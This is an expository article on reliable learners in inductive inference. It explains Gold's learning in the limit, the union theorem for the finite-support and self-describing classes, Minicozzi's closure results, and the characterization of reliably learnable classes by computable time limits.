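# Reliable Learners: Machines That Signal What They Cannot Learn by Never Settling on an Answer

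## Learning in the limit, and learners that settle on a wrong answer

A reliable learner is an algorithm that receives more and more values of an unknown function and settles on a final answer only if that answer is correct. Researchers study such learners in inductive inference, a field between computability theory and machine learning concerned with which rules an algorithm can recover from examples. In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) compare this task to that of a physicist who measures a quantity at several points, guesses the law behind the measurements, and replaces the guess when a new measurement contradicts it.

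The field's basic model comes from E. Mark Gold. An ordinary decision procedure halts after a finite time and gives its answer. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) studied procedures that never halt and instead produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such a procedure solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some finite point on, all its guesses are correct and the same. Gold developed this into a full model of learning in a 1967 paper. The model sets a standard only for the functions a learner is supposed to handle. On other functions, the learner can settle permanently on a wrong answer with no outward sign of the error, and reliability is a condition that rules this out.

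### Programs, data and conjectures

In Gold's model, a learner identifies a function by giving the number of a program that computes it. Every program is a finite text, so one can list all the programs in a programming language, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length, and number them from 0. Each program takes a natural number as input and either halts and returns a natural number or runs forever. A function from natural numbers to natural numbers, such as squaring, is recursive if some program halts on every input and returns the function's value. Each recursive function has infinitely many programs, since adding a useless instruction to a program changes its number but not its behavior.

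Programs that run forever cause most of the difficulties in this subject. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Someone who has watched a program run for an hour without a result cannot in general tell whether it will eventually halt or run forever.

The learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), ... one at a time. After each value it outputs a conjecture, which is the number of a program. If a conjecture differs from the previous one, the learner has made a mind change. The learner converges if, from some step on, it repeats the same conjecture forever. For example, a learner that sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 might conjecture a program for the powers of two. If f actually gives the maximum number of regions that chords between points on a circle can cut the disc into, the next value is 31, and the learner has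 to change its conjecture.

A learner learns a class of recursive functions in the limit if, on every function in the class, it converges to a program that computes that function. LIM is the collection of all classes that some learner can learn in this way. (Much of the literature writes Ex, for "explain", instead of LIM.) The same learner must work for the whole class. A class with a single member is trivial, because a learner can ignore the data and output one fixed program. Early conjectures can be arbitrarily bad, including programs that never halt.

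Two details of the definition do not matter. Gold's learner may fail to output anything on data from outside its class, but Gold showed how to turn any such learner into one that always answers and learns at least as much. After n values, the new learner runs the old one for a limited number of steps on each initial stretch of the data and repeats the answer from the longest stretch on which the old learner finished. It reaches the same final conjecture, but later. Zeugmann and Zilles point out that the order of the data does not matter either, because a learner that receives the values out of order can wait until the gaps are filled.

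### Learning from a list

Some classes are easy to learn because all their members appear on a computable list of recursive functions, meaning a list for which one algorithm computes the value of the i-th function at x for every i and x. NUM is the collection of these classes. The learner conjectures the first function on the list that agrees with all the data so far. Every function on the list has a value everywhere, so each comparison takes a finite time. The data eventually contradict every wrong candidate ahead of the target, and the learner settles on the first correct entry. Gold called this method identification by enumeration.

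If the target is at position n, the method can need as many as n mind changes. Barzdin and Freivalds found a much faster method for predicting the next value of functions that take only the values 0 and 1. It predicts by a vote among the candidates that still fit the data, and its number of errors grows only like the logarithm of n. Machine learning researchers now call it the halving algorithm.

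NUM is rich enough to contain the class of all primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable with loops whose length is fixed before the loop begins. Barzdin and Freivalds also showed that a class belongs to NUM if and only if there is one recursive function t such that every member of the class has a program that halts within t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs n.

The class of all recursive functions is not in NUM. Suppose a computable list contained them all, and let g(x) be one more than the x-th function's value at x. Then g is recursive but differs from every function on the list, which is a contradiction.

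A standard example of a class in NUM is the finite-support class, written U0. It consists of the recursive functions that are zero on all but finitely many inputs, such as the function with values 3, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, …. An algorithm can list the class by running through all finite sequences of numbers and continuing each with zeros. A learner can also work directly from the data, conjecturing a program that reproduces the values up to the last nonzero one and returns zero after that. On the example, it changes its conjecture only once, when the 5 arrives.

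### A class whose members name their own programs

The self-describing class, Usd, consists of the recursive functions whose value at 0 is the number of a program that computes them. For example, if f(0) is 7, then program 7 computes f. The learner for this class reads f(0) and outputs that number forever, so it is right from the first step and makes no mind changes. The class satisfies every clause of Gold's definition, even though the function itself supplies the answer. It remains learnable when the data can arrive in any order, because the learner can wait for f(0).

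Now suppose this learner runs on a function outside the class, with first value 7, that program 7 does not compute. The learner outputs 7 forever, so it converges at once to a wrong program. Its outputs are exactly those it would produce on a self-describing function with the same first value. Infinitely many recursive functions have first value 7, and program 7 computes at most one of them, so the learner is wrong on all the others.

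A careful user might run program 7 and compare its outputs with the data. Sometimes this exposes the error, because an output disagrees with the data. But program 7 may never halt on input 1. Then the user never gets an output to compare with f(1) and, however long they wait, can't tell the program from a correct but very slow one.

The learner for the finite-support class behaves differently on a function it cannot learn. On the function that is 1 everywhere, it conjectures 1, 0, 0, 0, … after one value, 1, 1, 0, 0, … after two values, and so on. It changes its conjecture at every step and never settles on one. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle ask for this behavior in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines* (1994), where they require that learning devices "should not mislead us by converging to faulty programs".

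### Why nobody can see that a learner has converged

Convergence depends on the whole infinite run, but a user sees only a finite part of it. Suppose the finite-support learner has received 3, 0, 5 and then a million zeros, and has kept the same conjecture throughout the zeros. That conjecture is final if the function stays at zero, but not if the next value is 8. Both continuations belong to the class, so even a user who knows that the target has finite support cannot tell from the data whether the conjecture is final. Balbach (2026), in *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, states that, in general, it is undecidable whether a learner in Gold's sense has reached its final conjecture. A user also cannot tell that a learner will keep changing its conjecture forever, because any change may be the last.

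One can instead require the learner to announce when it is done. In *finite learning* the learner outputs "don't know yet" until it is ready, and then gives one conjecture that it may not revise. The finite-support class is not finitely learnable. On the function that is zero everywhere, the learner would have to commit after finitely many zeros, but infinitely many other functions in the class begin with the same zeros. Zeugmann and Zilles attribute to Lindner the general result that a finitely learnable class cannot contain a function whose every finite initial segment is shared by some other function in the class.

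The self-describing class, by contrast, is finitely learnable. Its learner can declare f(0) its final answer as soon as it sees that value, and this declaration is correct for every function in the class but false for any function outside it. An announcement of success can therefore be trusted only if the target belongs to the class, which the learner has done nothing to check.

### Programs that use their own number

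It is not obvious that the self-describing class has any members, let alone many. Stephen Kleene's fixed-point theorem, also called the recursion theorem, settles this. For any computable procedure that turns each program number j into a program number s(j), there is some number i for which programs i and s(i) compute the same function. In other words, the procedure leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. Balbach's version gives infinitely many such programs.

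In practice, the theorem lets us write a program as if it could use its own number. Let f be any recursive function, and suppose a program with a blank in it returns the number in the blank on input 0 and f(x) on input x + 1. Filling the blank with j gives program number s(j). By the theorem, some program i computes the same function as the version with i in the blank. That function has the values i, f(0), f(1), f(2), …, so it is self-describing.

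So the self-describing class contains a copy of every recursive function, shifted by one place. The class is therefore not in NUM. If a computable list contained it, deleting the first value of every function on the list would give a computable list containing all recursive functions, and no such list exists. But the trivial learner that repeats f(0) learns the class, so LIM is strictly larger than NUM.

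### Why no learner can handle both classes

Each of the two example classes is learnable, but two simple ways of combining their learners fail to learn both classes. One learner conjectures f(0) until the program with that number contradicts the data, then switches to the finite-support learner. It fails on a function i, 0, 0, 0, … where program i never halts on input 1, because the program never contradicts the data. Another learner drops program f(0) whenever the program is slow to confirm the latest values, and returns to it once it has confirmed them. On a self-describing function with a slow program, this learner may switch back and forth forever.

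The Latvian mathematician Janis Barzdin proved that every other plan fails too, so the union of the finite-support class and the self-describing class is not in LIM. Balbach, who has checked the result in the proof assistant Isabelle, gives a particularly clear version of the argument.

Suppose that a learner S learns the union. Every finite sequence of numbers is the beginning of some function with finite support, so S must give an answer on every finite sequence. For each number j, one now builds a function that starts with the value j and defeats S. The construction proceeds in stages, each of which extends the finite sequence b built so far:

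1. Feed S the sequence b followed by more and more zeros. The function that continues b with zeros forever has finite support, so S must eventually conjecture a correct program for it. Hence there is some number k such that, after b and k zeros, the conjecture of S is a program that returns 0 at the next place. A search that tries larger and larger k, and runs the programs for more and more steps, will find one.
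2. Extend b by those k zeros and then by a 1. The conjecture that S made just before the 1 is wrong about the new function.

Repeating these stages forever defines a function at every input, and the construction is computable, uniformly in j. S makes infinitely many wrong conjectures on this function. It either keeps changing its conjecture forever or settles on a program that returns 0 at infinitely many inputs where the function's value is 1.

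The function contains infinitely many 1s, so it lacks finite support, and so far it need not be self-describing either. The construction turns each j into a program for a function that starts with j. By the fixed-point theorem, there is some j for which program j computes the function built from j. That function is self-describing, so S was assumed to learn it. This contradiction proves the theorem.

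The argument counts only wrong conjectures, so it also applies to *behaviorally correct* learning, a looser standard that lets the learner keep switching between programs as long as all of them are correct from some point on. A still weaker standard can be met. Zeugmann and Zilles mention a learner that alternates between the conjectures of the two original learners. On every function in the union, at least half of its conjectures are eventually correct, but the user has no general way to tell which half.

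The union theorem implies that no learner can learn all recursive functions, since such a learner would also learn the union of the two classes. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) credits this conclusion to Gold's 1967 paper. It also follows directly from the construction above, without the fixed-point theorem, if we start with the empty sequence instead of j. The resulting function is recursive, and S fails on it. The union theorem further shows that the failure already occurs on the union of two classes that are each easy to learn.

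The obstacle is that a learner cannot distinguish a slow program from one that never halts, which is also why the naive attempts to combine the two learners failed. Papazov and Flammarion show that all recursive functions become learnable in the limit if each value f(x) comes with a rough upper bound on the number of steps its computation took. Restricting the class of functions can also overcome the obstacle. For example, the functions computable in polynomial time are learnable from their values alone.

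## What a reliable learner is

The learner for the finite-support class never settles on a wrong program, whatever function it receives, whereas the learner for the self-describing class does so for almost every function outside its class. Blum and Blum (*Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference*, 1975) and Minicozzi (*Some natural properties of strong-identification in inductive inference*, 1976) defined the property that separates the two. Minicozzi called it strong identification, but it is now called reliability.

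### The definition

The definition involves two sets of functions. One is the class U of recursive functions that the learner has to learn. The other is the universe M, the functions on which it must not mislead. In the version that Zeugmann and Zilles give, the learner is an algorithm that produces an output on every finite sequence of data. It learns U reliably on M if two conditions hold:

1. On every function in U, the learner converges to a program that computes the function.
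2. On every function in M, if the learner converges at all, it converges to a program that computes the function.

Condition 1 is Gold's. Condition 2 applies only if the learner converges, and the learner is free not to. A learner that ignores the data and outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, … never converges, so it satisfies condition 2 on any universe but learns nothing. Reliability alone is therefore easy to achieve, but it is hard to be reliable on a large universe and still learn an interesting class.

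The learner must also produce an output on all data. If it could stop producing outputs, its last conjecture would stand forever uncorrected, and the user could not tell whether it had stopped or was still computing.

How demanding condition 2 is depends on the universe M. If M is the same as U, condition 2 follows from condition 1, and the definition reduces to ordinary learning in the limit. Usually M is much larger, and a common choice is the set of all recursive functions. *Refutable Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* (Jain, Kinber and colleagues, 2001) uses this universe and states, as a "Correctness Lemma" that follows from the definition, that if a reliable learner converges on a recursive function, its final program computes that function.

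Another common choice is the set of all total functions, meaning all functions that have a value at every input, whether or not a program computes them. For example, no program computes the function whose value at n is 1 if program n halts on input n, and 0 otherwise. Every conjecture about this function is wrong, so a learner that is reliable on all total functions must keep changing its conjecture forever. A learner that is reliable only on the recursive functions may settle on a wrong program, and the user gets no warning. Requiring reliability on all total functions protects a user who cannot assume that the data come from a computable source, but it reduces what a learner can learn.

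The finite-support learner, which conjectures that the target is zero everywhere after the last nonzero value seen so far, is reliable on all total functions. It changes its conjecture whenever a new nonzero value arrives. If it converges, nonzero values must eventually stop arriving, so the target has finite support and the final conjecture is correct.

### A learner that is wrong at every step

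Let f be the function that is 1 at the inputs 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 everywhere else. It has infinitely many 1s, so it is outside the finite-support class. We now run the finite-support learner on f.

After f(0) = 0, the learner conjectures the function that is zero everywhere. It changes its conjecture at inputs 1, 10, 100, and every later power of ten. Each conjecture contains only finitely many 1s, so each is wrong. But they last longer and longer, with the one made at input 1 standing for 9 steps, the next for 90, and the next for 900. The conjecture made at input 100,000 correctly predicts the next 899,999 values before it fails at input 1,000,000.

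Over the inputs 0 to 999,999, the learner makes six mind changes. The function g is 1 at the same six inputs (1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000) and 0 at all others, so it has finite support. The first million values of f and g are the same, so the learner gives the same million outputs on both, with the same six mind changes. On g, it reached a correct program at input 100,000 and will never change it again, whereas on f all million outputs are wrong and every later output will be wrong too.

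The next value separates f from g, but f then looks like a function with seven 1s, so the same problem recurs. Counting mind changes doesn't help either. A finite-support function with a thousand nonzero values can cause about a thousand mind changes before the learner settles on the right answer, while f causes only twelve in the first trillion steps. The learner signals its failure on f by changing its answer infinitely many times, so no finite part of the run contains the signal.

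The user cannot get around this by accepting a conjecture once it has stood for some fixed multiple of the steps the learner took to reach it, because any such rule fails on a function whose 1s are sparse enough. If the multiple is eight, the conjecture from input 100,000 is accepted shortly after input 900,000, although it is wrong, and the same thing happens at every later power of ten. A multiple of 100 rejects all these conjectures but fails on the function that is 1 at the powers of 1,000.

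### Mind changes as error messages

When a reliable learner changes its output, it withdraws its previous conjecture. In *One-Sided Error Probabilistic Inductive Inference and Reliable Frequency Identification*, Kinber and Zeugmann (1991) interpret each such mind change as an error message to the outside world. On a function in the universe, the learner sends finitely many error messages if it learns the function and infinitely many if it does not.

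The word "error" is slightly imprecise, because replacing one correct program with another also counts as a mind change. A single message concerns only the last conjecture and does not mean that the learner has failed to learn the target, since the learner sends six messages on g and still learns it.

Kinber and Zeugmann then make the messages explicit. Their learner outputs a pair (i, b), where i is the number of a program and b is a bit. The pair with b = 0 is an error message, while b = 1 "indicates that M trusts in its current hypothesis", where M is the learner. The reason for the extra bit is behaviorally correct learning, where a successful learner may keep switching among correct programs forever, so that endless mind changes can no longer serve as the sign of failure. With the bit, they can define reliability for this standard too. On every function in the universe, one of two things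 must happen:

- From some step on, every output has b = 1 and a program that computes the function.
- Infinitely many outputs have b = 0.

A bit of 1 does not guarantee that the program beside it is correct, and Kinber and Zeugmann say they do not require this. Suppose we attach a bit to each output of the finite-support learner, 0 at a mind change and 1 otherwise. On the powers-of-ten function, six of its first million outputs then carry a 0, and the other 999,994 carry a 1 beside a wrong program.

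The bit adds no power for learners that must settle on a single program. Any ordinary reliable learner can mark its mind changes with a 0, as in the example. To convert a learner with the bit into an ordinary one, we replace each output that carries a 0 with the number of data values seen so far. This number keeps growing, so infinitely many 0s cause infinitely many mind changes, while finitely many 0s do not prevent convergence. Jain and colleagues prove the equivalence this way, using a special symbol instead of the 0.

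Kinber and Zeugmann point out that the learner could convey the same message without sending a 0, by outputting a program that halts on all the inputs seen so far and gives a wrong value on each. A user who runs this program will notice that something is wrong.

### Going through a list is always reliable

Identification by enumeration, which conjectures the first function on a computable list that agrees with the data, also gives a reliable learner. If the target is not on the list, there may be no function on it that fits the data, and a search through the whole list would never end. Case and colleagues have the learner check only the first n entries after n values, so that each step finishes. If none of those entries fits, the learner outputs the number n as a stopgap.

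Suppose the list consists of the functions 0, x, 2x, 3x, …, numbered from 0. If the target is 5x, the learner receives 0, 5, 10, 15, …. Entry 0 fits the first value but not the second, so the learner outputs stopgaps until it has six values and may check entry 5, which it then keeps. If the target is x², the learner receives 0, 1, 4, 9, …. It conjectures 0 after the first value and x after the second. No function on the list fits the first three values, so from then on the learner outputs the stopgaps 3, 4, 5, 6, … and never converges.

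If the learner converges on a total function, it has used only finitely many stopgaps, because they are all different. From some point on, it therefore outputs a single program from the list, one that agrees with all the data received so far. Since this output never changes, the program agrees with the data at every input and so computes the target. Hence every class in NUM has a learner that is reliable on all total functions.

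The proof requires every function on the list to have a value for every input. If the list contained all programs, the data might never contradict a wrong program that fails to halt on some input, and the learner could keep it forever.

Case and colleagues call a learner *Popperian* if, on all data, each of its conjectures computes a function defined on every input. The name comes from Karl Popper's principle that a scientific explanation must be refutable. They show that Popperian learners can learn exactly the classes in NUM. But refutable conjectures are not enough for reliability. A learner that always conjectures the zero function is Popperian, yet it keeps that conjecture even after the data have refuted it. Identification by enumeration is reliable because it also drops any conjecture that the data refute.

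### Combining reliable learners

In ordinary learning in the limit, two classes can each be learnable even though their union is not, as the finite-support and self-describing classes show. Minicozzi proved that reliable learning is closed under union. If two classes lie inside the same universe and each has a learner that is reliable on that universe, then a single reliable learner learns both. The same is true for infinitely many classes if an algorithm can list their learners.

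Kinber and Zeugmann give a proof that follows Minicozzi's idea. Let L0, L1, L2, … be the listed learners. The combined learner runs them all on the data and keeps a weight for each, which is the number of steps since that learner last changed its mind. It proceeds as follows:

1. At each step, let one more learner join, with weight zero. Add 1 to the weight of every learner that has kept its conjecture, and set the weight of every learner that has changed its mind back to zero.
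2. Pick the learner with the greatest weight, or the earliest on the list if there is a tie.
3. If this is the same learner as in the previous step and its weight is not zero, output its conjecture. Otherwise output an error message, for instance a number never used before.

Suppose the target is in the universe and some learner on the list, say L5, learns it. From some step on, L5 no longer changes its mind, so its weight grows by 1 at every step, which is the fastest any weight can grow. A learner that joins or changes its mind later therefore stays behind L5 for good, and only finitely many learners can still be ahead. Each of these that fails on the target will eventually change its mind, because it is reliable, and then it falls behind too. In the end the combined learner follows one learner forever, either L5 or another that has also converged, and reliability ensures that its program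 is correct.

If no learner on the list learns the target, every one of them changes its mind infinitely often. The weight of whichever learner the combination is following eventually drops to zero. At that step the combination either moves to another learner or finds all weights at zero, and it sends an error message either way. So it never converges, as reliability requires.

For example, let L0 be the finite-support learner, and for each other number c, let Lc be the corresponding learner for functions that equal c on all but finitely many inputs. Lc conjectures the data up to the last value different from c, followed by c forever. The combined learner learns every function that is eventually constant. On the data 7, 2, 2, 2, …, L2 is correct from the first value on, while every other learner changes its conjecture at each new 2. On the powers-of-ten function, L0 loses its weight at every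 power of ten, and no other learner can replace it for long, so the combined learner signals its failure by never settling on an answer.

The same procedure fails when it combines the finite-support learner and the self-describing learner. The self-describing learner outputs f(0) forever, so its weight never returns to zero. On the data 7, 5, 0, 0, 0, …, the finite-support learner changes its output when the 5 arrives and is correct from then on. But its weight stays one below the self-describing learner's, so the combination outputs 7 forever, even if program 7 computes a different function. Weights are useful only if every learner that fails keeps changing its output.

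The theorem requires that the classes lie inside the universe and that an algorithm can list the learners. The first restriction is needed because learners need not keep changing their minds when they fail on functions outside the universe. If the universe were empty, every learner would be reliable, and the union of learnable classes could again be unlearnable, as in ordinary learning. The second is needed because every recursive function has its own reliable learner, which conjectures a program for that function until the data contradict it and then changes its mind at every step. If all these learners could be combined, the result would learn every recursive function, which is impossible. So no algorithm can list a reliable learner for each recursive function.

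The union theorem also makes teams of reliable learners unnecessary. In *team learning*, several learners work on the same data, and the team succeeds if at least one member does. Zeugmann and Zilles give the example of exploring a planet that may fit any of several models. If the models are too different for one robot to learn them all, one can send several robots, hoping that one learns the right model. Larger teams of ordinary learners can learn more. Kinber and Zeugmann remark that studying teams of reliable learners makes no sense, since a single reliable learner can replace the whole team.

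### Changing finitely many values

Minicozzi's other closure theorem is that if a class of functions has a learner that is reliable on all total functions, or on all recursive functions, then so does the class formed by adding every function that differs from a member at only finitely many inputs.

The polynomials with natural-number coefficients can be put on a computable list, so identification by enumeration learns them reliably. Suppose the target is x² except at 7, where its value is 50 instead of 49. The learner will never settle on a program for this function, because no polynomial equals it.

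The union theorem gives a way to repair this. A patch is a finite list of inputs with a new value for each, such as "at 7, use 49". Each patch defines a learner that makes these replacements in the data and runs the polynomial learner on the result. When the polynomial learner outputs a program, the new learner modifies it to return the original values at the patched inputs. With the patch "at 7, use 49", the polynomial learner receives the values of x² and converges. The modified program correctly returns 50 at 7 and x² elsewhere.

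Each of these learners is reliable. If one converges, then the polynomial learner converges on the patched data, which still come from a function in the universe. The polynomial learner is therefore correct about the patched function, and restoring the original values gives a correct program for the target. Different programs must remain different after this modification, or a mind change by the polynomial learner could disappear. Adding useless instructions can keep the programs different. An algorithm can list all patches, so the union theorem combines their learners into one. If the target is a polynomial with finitely many changes, one of the patches restores the polynomial, so the combined learner learns the target. The construction does not rely on any special property of polynomials.

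The learner need not know in advance how many values have changed, or where. It learns the changed function, including the 50 at input 7, rather than treating the 50 as a mistake in the data. The theorem also rules out any reliable learner for the self-describing class on the recursive functions, since every recursive function differs from some self-describing function in at most its first value.

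### Learners that always converge

A learner is *confident* on a universe of functions if it converges on every one of them, correctly or not. The learner for the self-describing class is confident on all total functions, so the fact that it has settled on an answer is no evidence that the answer is right.

The finite-support class has a reliable learner but no confident one. Suppose that L learns the class, and let b be any finite sequence of data. Continuing b with zeros gives one finite-support function, and continuing it with a 1 and then zeros gives another. L must converge to different programs on these two functions, so on at least one of them it must abandon the conjecture it made after b. An algorithm can find such a mind change by running L on longer and longer parts of both continuations, then extend b up to that point and repeat. This produces a recursive function on which L changes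 its mind infinitely often. The argument does not assume that L is reliable, so every learner for the class fails to converge on some recursive function.

No learner can be both confident and reliable on the set of all recursive functions. A confident learner converges on every recursive function and a reliable one converges only to correct programs, so a learner that was both would learn every recursive function, which no learner can do. The contradiction disappears if the learner may also converge to an output that is not a program, such as a special symbol for failure.

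## How much can be learned reliably

A learner that is reliable on a large universe is also reliable on every smaller one, so enlarging the universe can only reduce what is learnable. R-REL is the collection of classes that have a learner reliable on all recursive functions, and T-REL is the corresponding collection for all total functions. P-REL uses the largest universe, the partial functions, which may lack a value at some inputs. There the learner receives the values that exist, each with its input and in any order, and a program is correct if it returns all of them. Zeugmann and Zilles arrange these collections in a chain that ends with LIM, the classes learnable in the limit with no promise about other functions:

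P-REL ⊂ T-REL ⊂ R-REL ⊂ LIM

Every inclusion is strict, meaning that each collection lacks some class that the next one contains. NUM, the collection of classes that fit on a computable list, lies strictly inside P-REL. So even under the most demanding kind of reliability, machines can learn more classes than they could by going through such a list.

### The self-describing class has no reliable learner

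The last inclusion is the easiest to prove. The self-describing class is in LIM because a learner can read a correct program number from f(0). Suppose some learner L also learned this class reliably on all recursive functions.

1. Let f be any recursive function. By the fixed-point theorem, some program i returns i on input 0 and f(x) on every other input x. For the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, …, program i computes i, 1, 4, 9, ….
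2. The function that program i computes is self-describing, and it differs from f at most at input 0. Hence every recursive function is a self-describing function with at most one value changed.
3. By Minicozzi's theorem on finite changes, L would yield a reliable learner for all functions that differ from a self-describing one at finitely many inputs. This learner would learn every recursive function.
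4. No learner learns every recursive function, so L does not exist.

The learner in step 3 runs a copy of L on the sequence j, f(1), f(2), … for every number j. One of these sequences is self-describing, and the copy that receives it settles on a correct program. The unsuccessful copies keep changing their answers because L is reliable.

### Measuring running time

The other inclusions depend on how long functions take to compute. In 1967 Manuel Blum gave an abstract definition of computational cost that covers many different machines. It assigns a cost Φᵢ(x) to program i on input x, subject to two axioms:

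1. Φᵢ(x) has a value exactly when program i halts on input x.
2. An algorithm can decide, for all i, x and y, whether Φᵢ(x) = y.

The number of steps satisfies both conditions, since one can run the program for y steps and check whether it halts at step y. Memory use also satisfies both, provided it is left undefined for a program that runs forever in bounded memory. The program's output does not qualify as a cost because, although it has a value exactly when the program halts, no algorithm can decide whether a given program returns y on input x. From here on, the cost is the number of steps unless stated otherwise.

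The second axiom lets a learner decide whether a program halts within 1,000 steps, although no learner can decide in general whether a program halts. A learner that has a time limit for computing the target on each input could therefore drop any program that exceeds the limit or returns a wrong value.

Papazov and Flammarion get the time limit from measurement. They imagine a robot that types an input into a terminal and times the answer with its own clock. Their learner looks for the Turing machine with the fewest states that fits the observations, which takes super-exponential time in the size of the target's program. A learner that sees only f(0), f(1), f(2), … has no clock readings, so it must compute a time limit from the values themselves.

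### Time limits computed from values

An operator O takes a function f and an input x and computes a number O(f, x) from finitely many values of f. O limits a class of functions if every f in the class has a program that takes at most O(f, x) steps on all but finitely many inputs x. For example, if O(f, x) = 10·f(x) + x², a function in the class can take very long to compute at x only if its value there is very large.

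Each collection in the chain corresponds to a type of limit. A class belongs to the collection if and only if a single limit of that type covers all the class's members.

| Collection | Time limit at input x | Functions for which the limit must have a value everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| NUM | t(x), which ignores f | All functions |
| P-REL | h(x, f(x)), which uses only the value at x | All functions, wherever they have a value |
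| T-REL | O(f, x) | All total functions |
| R-REL | O(f, x) | All recursive functions |
| LIM | O(f, x) | The functions in the class |

Blum and Blum proved the characterizations of P-REL and R-REL in 1975, and Grabowski proved that of T-REL in 1986. The LIM characterization is a variant of a result by Wiehagen. A *general recursive* operator maps every total function to a total function. The R-REL row uses *total effective* operators, which turn a program for any recursive function into a program for another recursive function. The formula looks the same in the last three rows, but they differ in how far beyond the class the operator must work.

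Zeugmann, in *On the Interplay Between Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions, Complexity Theory*, points out that this also explains which collections are closed under union. If O₁ limits one class in R-REL and O₂ limits another, the larger of O₁(f, x) and O₂(f, x) limits both, and it exists for every recursive f. In LIM, O₂ may be undefined on functions in the first class. For example, a natural limit for the self-describing class is the number of steps that program f(0) takes on x. If program i never halts on input 1, this limit is undefined at 1 for the function i, 0, 0, 0, …, so it cannot be combined in this way with a limit for the finite-support class.

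### From a reliable learner to a time limit

Suppose that a learner S learns a class reliably on all total functions. To compute O(f, x), give S the values f(0), …, f(x) and let j be its conjecture. Then alternate between two searches:

- Give S the further values f(x + 1), f(x + 2), … and look for a conjecture different from j. If one appears, set O(f, x) = 0.
- Run program j on input x for more and more steps. If it halts, set O(f, x) to the number of steps it took.

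For every total function f, one of the searches must end. If the first never ends, S has settled on j. Since S is reliable, program j computes f, so it halts on input x and the second search ends. The proof uses reliability only in this step.

The operator also limits the class. On a function f in the class, S eventually settles on a correct program i. From then on, the first search finds nothing, and O(f, x) is the number of steps that program i takes on x.

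This construction fails with the learner for the self-describing class. Let f(0) be 7, and suppose that program 7 never halts on input 3. The learner outputs 7 forever, so neither search ends at x = 3, and O(f, 3) has no value.

For a learner that is reliable only on the recursive functions, the same two searches give a limit for every recursive function. On a noncomputable function, the learner may settle on a wrong program that fails to halt on some input, and then both searches can run forever. This is why R-REL needs only the weaker kind of operator.

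### From a time limit to a reliable learner

For the converse, suppose that a general recursive operator O limits a class. The limit may fail at finitely many inputs, so the learner guesses a number k to cover the exceptions along with a program i. It goes through all pairs (i, k) in some fixed order:

1. Take the next pair (i, k) and conjecture program i.
2. For x = 0, 1, 2, …, compute O(f, x) from the data. Run program i on x for at most k or O(f, x) steps, whichever is larger, and check that it halts and returns f(x).
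3. If a check fails, drop the pair and return to step 1. Otherwise keep conjecturing i and go on to the next x.

Each check ends in finite time because O(f, x) has a value and the program has a limited number of steps. The learner repeats its current conjecture while waiting for the data or a calculation.

If f is in the class, some correct program i stays within the limit on all but finitely many inputs. A large enough k covers the remaining inputs, so the pair (i, k) passes every check and the learner never moves past it. If the learner converges on any total function, it eventually stays with one pair forever, since moving through infinitely many pairs would cause infinitely many mind changes. The program in that pair returns f(x) on every input, so it is correct. The proof for R-REL is the same, except that the limit exists only for recursive functions and the learner is reliable only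 on those.

This learner also drops correct programs that are too slow, because a program that takes longer than k or O(f, x) steps fails the check at x. The learner can still learn f as long as some other program for f is fast enough.

### Functions whose values record running times

The P-REL row allows functions that take long to compute when their values are large. One example is the class of running-time functions, which contains, for each program i that halts on every input, the function whose value at x is Φᵢ(x). By the second axiom, a learner can always check whether Φᵢ(x) equals a given value, even if program i doesn't halt on x. It can therefore go through all programs in order and drop those whose running times don't fit the data. On partial functions, too, it settles only on a program that agrees with every value it receives. The class is therefore in P-REL.

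The class is not in NUM. If a computable list contained the class, let b(x) be the largest value at x among the first x + 1 functions on the list. Each function on the list is then at most b from some input on. But one can write a program that runs for more than b(x) steps on every input x. Its running time belongs to the class but exceeds b everywhere, so it cannot be on the list.

To go from P-REL to T-REL, Zeugmann and Zilles use self-describing functions whose values also set time limits. A function f belongs to this class if program f(0) computes f and takes at most f(x + 1) steps on each input x. For example, if the values of f begin 7, 40, 12, 90, then program 7 must return 7 on input 0 within 40 steps, 40 on input 1 within 12 steps, and 12 on input 2 within 90 steps. The operator O(f, x) = f(x + 1) is general recursive and bounds these running times, so the class is in T-REL.

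A limit of the form h(x, f(x)) cannot look at the next value. To see that no such limit covers the class, take any computable h. The fixed-point theorem gives a program i that returns i on input 0 and calculates each later value f(x + 1) as follows:

1. Count the steps that program i takes on input x. Call this number T. The next value will be T or T + 1, and either satisfies the condition for the class.
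2. Choose a program e by a schedule that gives every program infinitely many turns. Run e on input x + 1 for h(x + 1, T) or h(x + 1, T + 1) steps, whichever is more.
3. If e returns T within that time, set f(x + 1) = T + 1. Otherwise set f(x + 1) = T.

If program e computes f, it must exceed the time limit h at each of its turns, because any answer it returned within the limit would be wrong. So every program for f exceeds h infinitely often, even though f belongs to the class. The class is therefore in T-REL but not in P-REL. P-REL also consists of exactly the classes that can be learned under a strict form of learning in which every conjecture must agree with the data.

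### Yes-or-no functions

Many learning problems concern functions whose only values are 0 and 1, such as the function that is 1 at the primes and 0 elsewhere. A single value of such a function cannot encode a running time of a million steps. A class of these functions can be learned reliably on all total functions only if it is in NUM.

Zeugmann derives this from a theorem of Meyer and Fischer. An operator M is monotone if, whenever f(x) ≤ g(x) at almost all x (all but finitely many), M(f, x) ≤ M(g, x) at almost all x. Meyer and Fischer showed that every general recursive operator O has a monotone general recursive operator M with O(f, x) ≤ M(f, x) at almost all x. A yes-or-no function never exceeds the function u that is 1 everywhere. So if O limits a class of yes-or-no functions, the single function t(x) = M(u, x) limits it too. Each function in the class then has a program that runs within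 t(x) steps at almost all x, and every class with such a shared time bound is in NUM.

A direct argument also shows the collapse. For a fixed input x, an algorithm can run O on all sequences of zeros and ones of length n, for larger and larger n. At some length, O has produced a value at x on every sequence. Otherwise, there would be arbitrarily long sequences on which O produces no value at x. Each sequence can be extended in only two ways, so there would then be an infinite sequence of zeros and ones with no value at x on any of its initial parts. But that infinite sequence is a total function, on which O must have a value. The algorithm can therefore find the required length and take the largest of the finitely many values as t(x).

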